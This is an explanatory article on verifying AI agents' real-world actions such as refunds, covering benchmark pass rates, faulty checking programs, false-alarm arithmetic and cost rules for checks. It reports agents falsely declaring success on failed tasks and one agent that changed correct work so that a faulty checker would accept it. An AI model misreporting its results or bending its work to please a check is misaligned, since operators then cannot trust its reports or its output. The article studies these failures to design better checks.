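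The agent must also tell the traveller that the hotel can't guarantee the room. The database has no field for this, and there are many good ways to phrase it, so Microsoft has a model check it by answering one narrow question: "Does the response say the preference is subject to availability?" For the refund email, the model would check whether the message claims that the money has already reached the customer's account. An ordinary program would still check the amount and the address.

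### Why one trial isn't enough

Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on 507 such tasks from five fictional businesses. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed 65.36% of all its trials. It passed 128 tasks (25.25%) every time and failed 45 every time. On the other 334 tasks, about two thirds of the set, it sometimes passed and sometimes failed with the same tools and starting data, so the result of a single trial on any of them would have depended on luck.

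If every task had the same 65% chance of passing, almost none would have passed all 20 trials (0.6536²⁰ ≈ 0.02%). So the average combines tasks the agent completes reliably with tasks it almost never completes. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 had nearly equal averages but differed greatly in consistency.

| Model | Average over all trials | Passed at least once in 20 | Passed all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
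| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 25.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91% | 70.02% | 13.81% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66% | 84.22% | 3.16% |

Newer models have replaced all three, so the levels are out of date. The last column is still the most relevant to a company, because a refund agent repeats the same kind of task thousands of times and each customer gets only one attempt. Twenty passes in a row is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since an agent that fails one time in eight would still do that about 7% of the time.

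The Microsoft team then sorted the failed runs by their main cause and averaged the shares.

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A tool error or failed lookup from which the agent didn't recover | 77.5% |
| A change to the wrong record, or with the wrong value or side effect | 12.1% |
| An incomplete, contradictory or premature answer | 7.9% |
| No attempt at the required change | 2.5% |

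The second row matters most for designing a check. In those runs the tool call succeeded and something in the database changed, so a check that only tested for a change would have passed them. They outnumber the runs in which the agent never tried by almost five to one.

### Reusing a check on new data

A template for refunds has to work on charges that its author never saw. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *AgentProofBench* whether checking programs still work when the data changes. They had two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, write programs that compare the records before and after a task in office software. They then changed the starting data while keeping the instruction and the program the same.

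In one task, the agent had to reassign a garden plot called B3 without changing its status. The plot was "Active" when the models wrote their programs and "Dormant" in the new data. One program had hard-coded "Active", so it rejected the correct result and accepted one in which the agent had wrongly reactivated the plot. A second program read the status from the baseline and got every case right.

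A refund condition can contain the same mistake. "The total refunded on ch_81 is $120" works for every charge with no earlier refund, so an engineer who tests it only on such charges won't notice the mistake. It fails when the customer has already received $50 back on the charge. At least one of the correct runs in the second test should therefore start from a charge with an earlier refund.

Each model wrote 96 programs, two for each of 48 tasks. On the changed data, 82 of Flash's programs and 79 of Pro's were right about every outcome. Of the 31 that weren't, 19 had already been wrong on the original data, so the change accounts for 12. When the models wrote new programs for the changed data, 82 of Flash's and 86 of Pro's were fully correct. Reusing the old programs therefore did little harm, though the difference of seven for Pro leaves some doubt.

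The programs were often too strict. Ning and colleagues examined 149 false rejections from 22 programs. In 109 of them, the program mishandled the form of a value or an identifier. In nine, it required something to stay unchanged when nobody had asked for that. Another eight occurred because the program didn't allow a legitimate alternative, and seven because it required an exact match. Editing the specific rules turned all 149 into acceptances, and the edited programs still rejected all 18 bad results available for a retest. Testing the programs on a varied set of correct runs could have exposed many of these faults before anyone relied on the programs.

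### What a false alarm can do

The same study used some of the programs to check results during live runs. When an agent finished, the program either released the result or told the agent that the check hadn't accepted it. After a result wasn't accepted, the agent could continue, up to twice. The study covered 44 pairings of an agent's run with a program.

In 33 of the 44 pairings, the program had made no mistakes on the test outcomes for that data, and 32 of those ended with a correct delivery. In the other 11, the program had made at least one mistake, and only one ended with a correct delivery. The pairings come from only 22 tasks, but the difference is very large.

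The agents finished correctly in 42 of the 44 runs, so releasing everything unchecked would have delivered 42 correct results, compared with 33 using the programs. In one run, the agent correctly assigned work to a company's current backend team, but the faulty program rejected this. The agent then moved two items to the old team, and the program accepted the result.

A plain message asking the agent to keep checking its work, with no program involved, kept all 42 correct. This is good evidence against putting untested checks in front of a capable agent, but weaker evidence against checks in general. Even a fairly good program would have been unlikely to help, because there were only two failures to catch and it could wrongly reject any of the 42 successes. The rejection message also didn't include what was wrong, whereas a refund harness can report which clause failed and doesn't have to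 leave the repair to the agent.

### The arithmetic of a check

How much a check helps depends on its two error rates and on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose 7% of 10,000 claims of success are false, the rate in Advani's benchmark counts. Suppose also that the check catches 95% of the false claims and wrongly flags 2% of the true ones.

- Of the 700 false claims, the check catches 665 and misses 35.
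- Of the 9,300 true claims, it passes 9,114 and raises a false alarm on 186.
- It passes 9,149 claims in all, of which 35 are false, or about 0.4%.
- It raises 851 alarms, of which 665 are real, or about 78%.

If the harness sent another $120 after each of the 186 false alarms without using an idempotency key, it would overpay customers by more than $22,000.

The table below repeats the calculation for other agents and checks. The third row uses AutomationBench, where the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks and wrongly declared success in 72% of its failures. If it also declared success whenever it succeeded, about 87% of its claims of success were false. The last two rows cover programs written by Flash and Flash itself as a judge that could query the data. They use error rates that Ning and colleagues measured on tasks involving sets of records.

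| Case | False claims before the check | Failures missed | False alarms | False claims after the check | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 7% | 5% | 2% | 0.4% | 78% |
| Better agent | 0.7% | 5% | 2% | 0.04% | 25% |
| Very hard tasks | 87% | 5% | 2% | 25% | Over 99% |
| Generated program | 7% | 3.5% | 22.2% | 0.3% | 25% |
| Model as judge | 7% | 31.7% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 79% |

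As agents improve, most of the alarms from a check with a fixed false-alarm rate will be false, and staff who find nothing wrong three times out of four may stop looking carefully. If an agent usually fails, even a good check isn't enough, because a quarter of what the check passes is still wrong.

The program misses few failures and takes about 0.6 seconds per result, but it holds up more than a fifth of good results. The judge holds up fewer good results but misses more failures and takes about 21 seconds per result. A program that checks refunds should raise fewer false alarms than the tested programs did, because the format of an amount or a charge number rarely varies.

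### Where a check is worth its cost

A check is worth running on an action if

p · d · H > c + (1 − p) · f · a + u / n

On the left, p is the probability that the action has failed without anyone noticing in time, d is the share of failures that the check catches, and H is the harm avoided by catching one. On the right, c is the time and queries that one check takes, f is the false-alarm rate, and a is the work of dealing with a false alarm. The last term divides the monthly upkeep, u, by the number of actions in a month, n.

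Suppose an unpaid refund costs the company $15 in complaints and staff time. Each check costs 1 cent, 2% of checks raise a false alarm that takes $3 of staff time, and upkeep is $500 a month for 10,000 refunds. If 7% of refunds are false successes, the check prevents about $1.00 of harm per refund and costs 12 cents. If the rate is 0.7%, the check prevents only 10 cents of harm, which is less than it costs. False alarms account for half the cost, so cutting their rate to 0.2% would make the check worthwhile again.

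The value of p is lower for failures that people would notice without a check. If the agent fails to close a ticket, the ticket stays in the queue, where somebody will probably see it. Nobody notices a missing refund until the customer complains.

For the email, the harness has a slightly different decision to make, because it can act on the belief that the refund went through, check first, or pass the case to a person. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyses this kind of choice for agents that rely on stored facts. Let p now be the probability that the belief is false, θ the harm of acting on a false belief, and κ the cost of not acting. After a check, the probability that the belief is false falls to p⁺ if the check confirms it and rises to p⁻ if it doesn't. The check can be worth something only if

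κ / p⁻ < θ < κ / p⁺

Outside that range, the check's result wouldn't change what the harness does. If p is 7%, the checker is right 95% of the time in both directions, and a person's attention costs $5, then p⁺ is about 0.4%, p⁻ is about 59%, and the range runs from roughly $8.50 to $1,270. Below $8.50, the harness may as well send the email without checking. Above $1,270, even a passed check leaves too much risk, and the case should go straight to a person. Any cost of running the check narrows the range.

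*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and Yan, 2026) has a program decide whether to run each tool call, verify it, try it in an isolated copy, ask the user to clarify, ask for approval or decline. The program bases this choice on the estimated chance of failure, the consequences and whether they can be undone. The tests were simulations that assumed how well each option works, so they compare ways of allocating scrutiny but don't measure how much that scrutiny helps. Giving each whole task a fixed risk budget increased simulated harm by about 12% at the same cost.

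### Spending a limited budget

Providers limit how many queries a company can send, and customers will wait only so long, so a harness may not be able to check everything. In that case, where it places the checks matters more than how many it runs. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compares schedules for when a verifier evaluates a coding agent's alternative next steps.

| When the verifier runs | Share of steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no verifier |
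|---|---|---|---|
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | Not given |
| While fixing the fault | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 times |
| While finishing the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 times |

The verifier ran about five times as often on the fixed schedule as at the end of the task, but the agent solved no more tasks, and the differences in tasks solved are small enough to be chance. *Sherlock* (2025) also found that, on the same budget, placing verifiers where errors had occurred before gave more accurate results than placing them randomly or at even intervals. Both studies concern the quality of an agent's work, not read-backs of outside effects. Still, if the harness could make only one query during the refund task, the best time would be between the refund and the email.

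Checking a random sample of actions takes fewer queries than checking them all, but it takes longer to learn how reliable the agent is. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tests a method that certifies a model on maths problems once enough checked answers support a limit on its error rate. The first certification came after about 70 answers when every answer was checked, and after about 705 when a random tenth were. A company that checks a random tenth of its refunds would likewise take about ten times as long to discover that a new version of its agent was failing.

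Running out of budget partway through the checks creates another danger. *Safe Under Budget?* gave a small model web tasks that required it to inspect certain evidence before acting. When the agent had enough budget to act but not to inspect everything, it sometimes acted anyway. A gate that required the evidence first reduced these cases, but the agent then left more tasks unfinished. For refunds, that is the right tradeoff. If the harness has no queries left, it returns "undetermined" and holds the email.

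The cheapest check may also be the most likely to fail when the action does. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a choice between a cheap check that relies on the same tool as the agent and a more expensive independent reviewer. When the shared tool degrades, the cheap check becomes unreliable just when the company needs it. A company that mostly uses the cheap check can also send a few cases a day to the independent reviewer and look for disagreements.

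Some verifiers make too many tool and model calls for live use. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes one that makes tens of these calls per run as it explores a computer for evidence of what an agent did. The paper recommends it for sorting training data and assigning rewards rather than for interactive work.

### The cost of writing conditions

A company with 200 tools may object that it can't write and maintain a six-clause condition for each of them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, supports this objection and calls specification a bottleneck. When models translate ordinary language into formal conditions, they usually produce well-formed conditions, but these often don't mean what the author intended, so a check built on them can give false assurance.

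Most tools don't need a condition. A tool that only reads data has no side effect to verify, and the cost rule excludes many of the rest. In the example, the company would write a condition for the refund tool first and might never write one for ticket labels.

The cost per use of a checking program falls quickly when the action is frequent. Ning and colleagues compared the fee for having a model write a checking program with the fee for having a model judge each result. The program became cheaper after a median of 12 uses for Flash and 10 for Pro, and after 36 at most. These figures include only model fees, which were a few cents per program. Having an engineer review a condition costs far more, so a company should expect to need many more uses to break even. A refund desk with 10,000 cases a month would still reach that number almost immediately.

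The survey's finding about meaning is harder to address, because a model can quickly draft a condition that looks right but is wrong. But the three tests apply no matter who wrote the condition. A draft with the wrong definition of "partial refund" will probably fail a correct run or pass a damaged one, and an engineer can build those runs once and reuse them on every later draft. They also help with maintenance. If the harness repeats them every night against the provider's test account, a renamed field causes a failed test instead of a morning of false alarms.

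An automated check is hard to justify for actions that are both rare and consequential, such as closing a business customer's account. If the action happens only three times a year, maintaining the check is a lot of work for each use, and its condition may be out of date whenever someone needs it. A member of staff can instead write down what should change, let the agent act, and then look up the account by hand.
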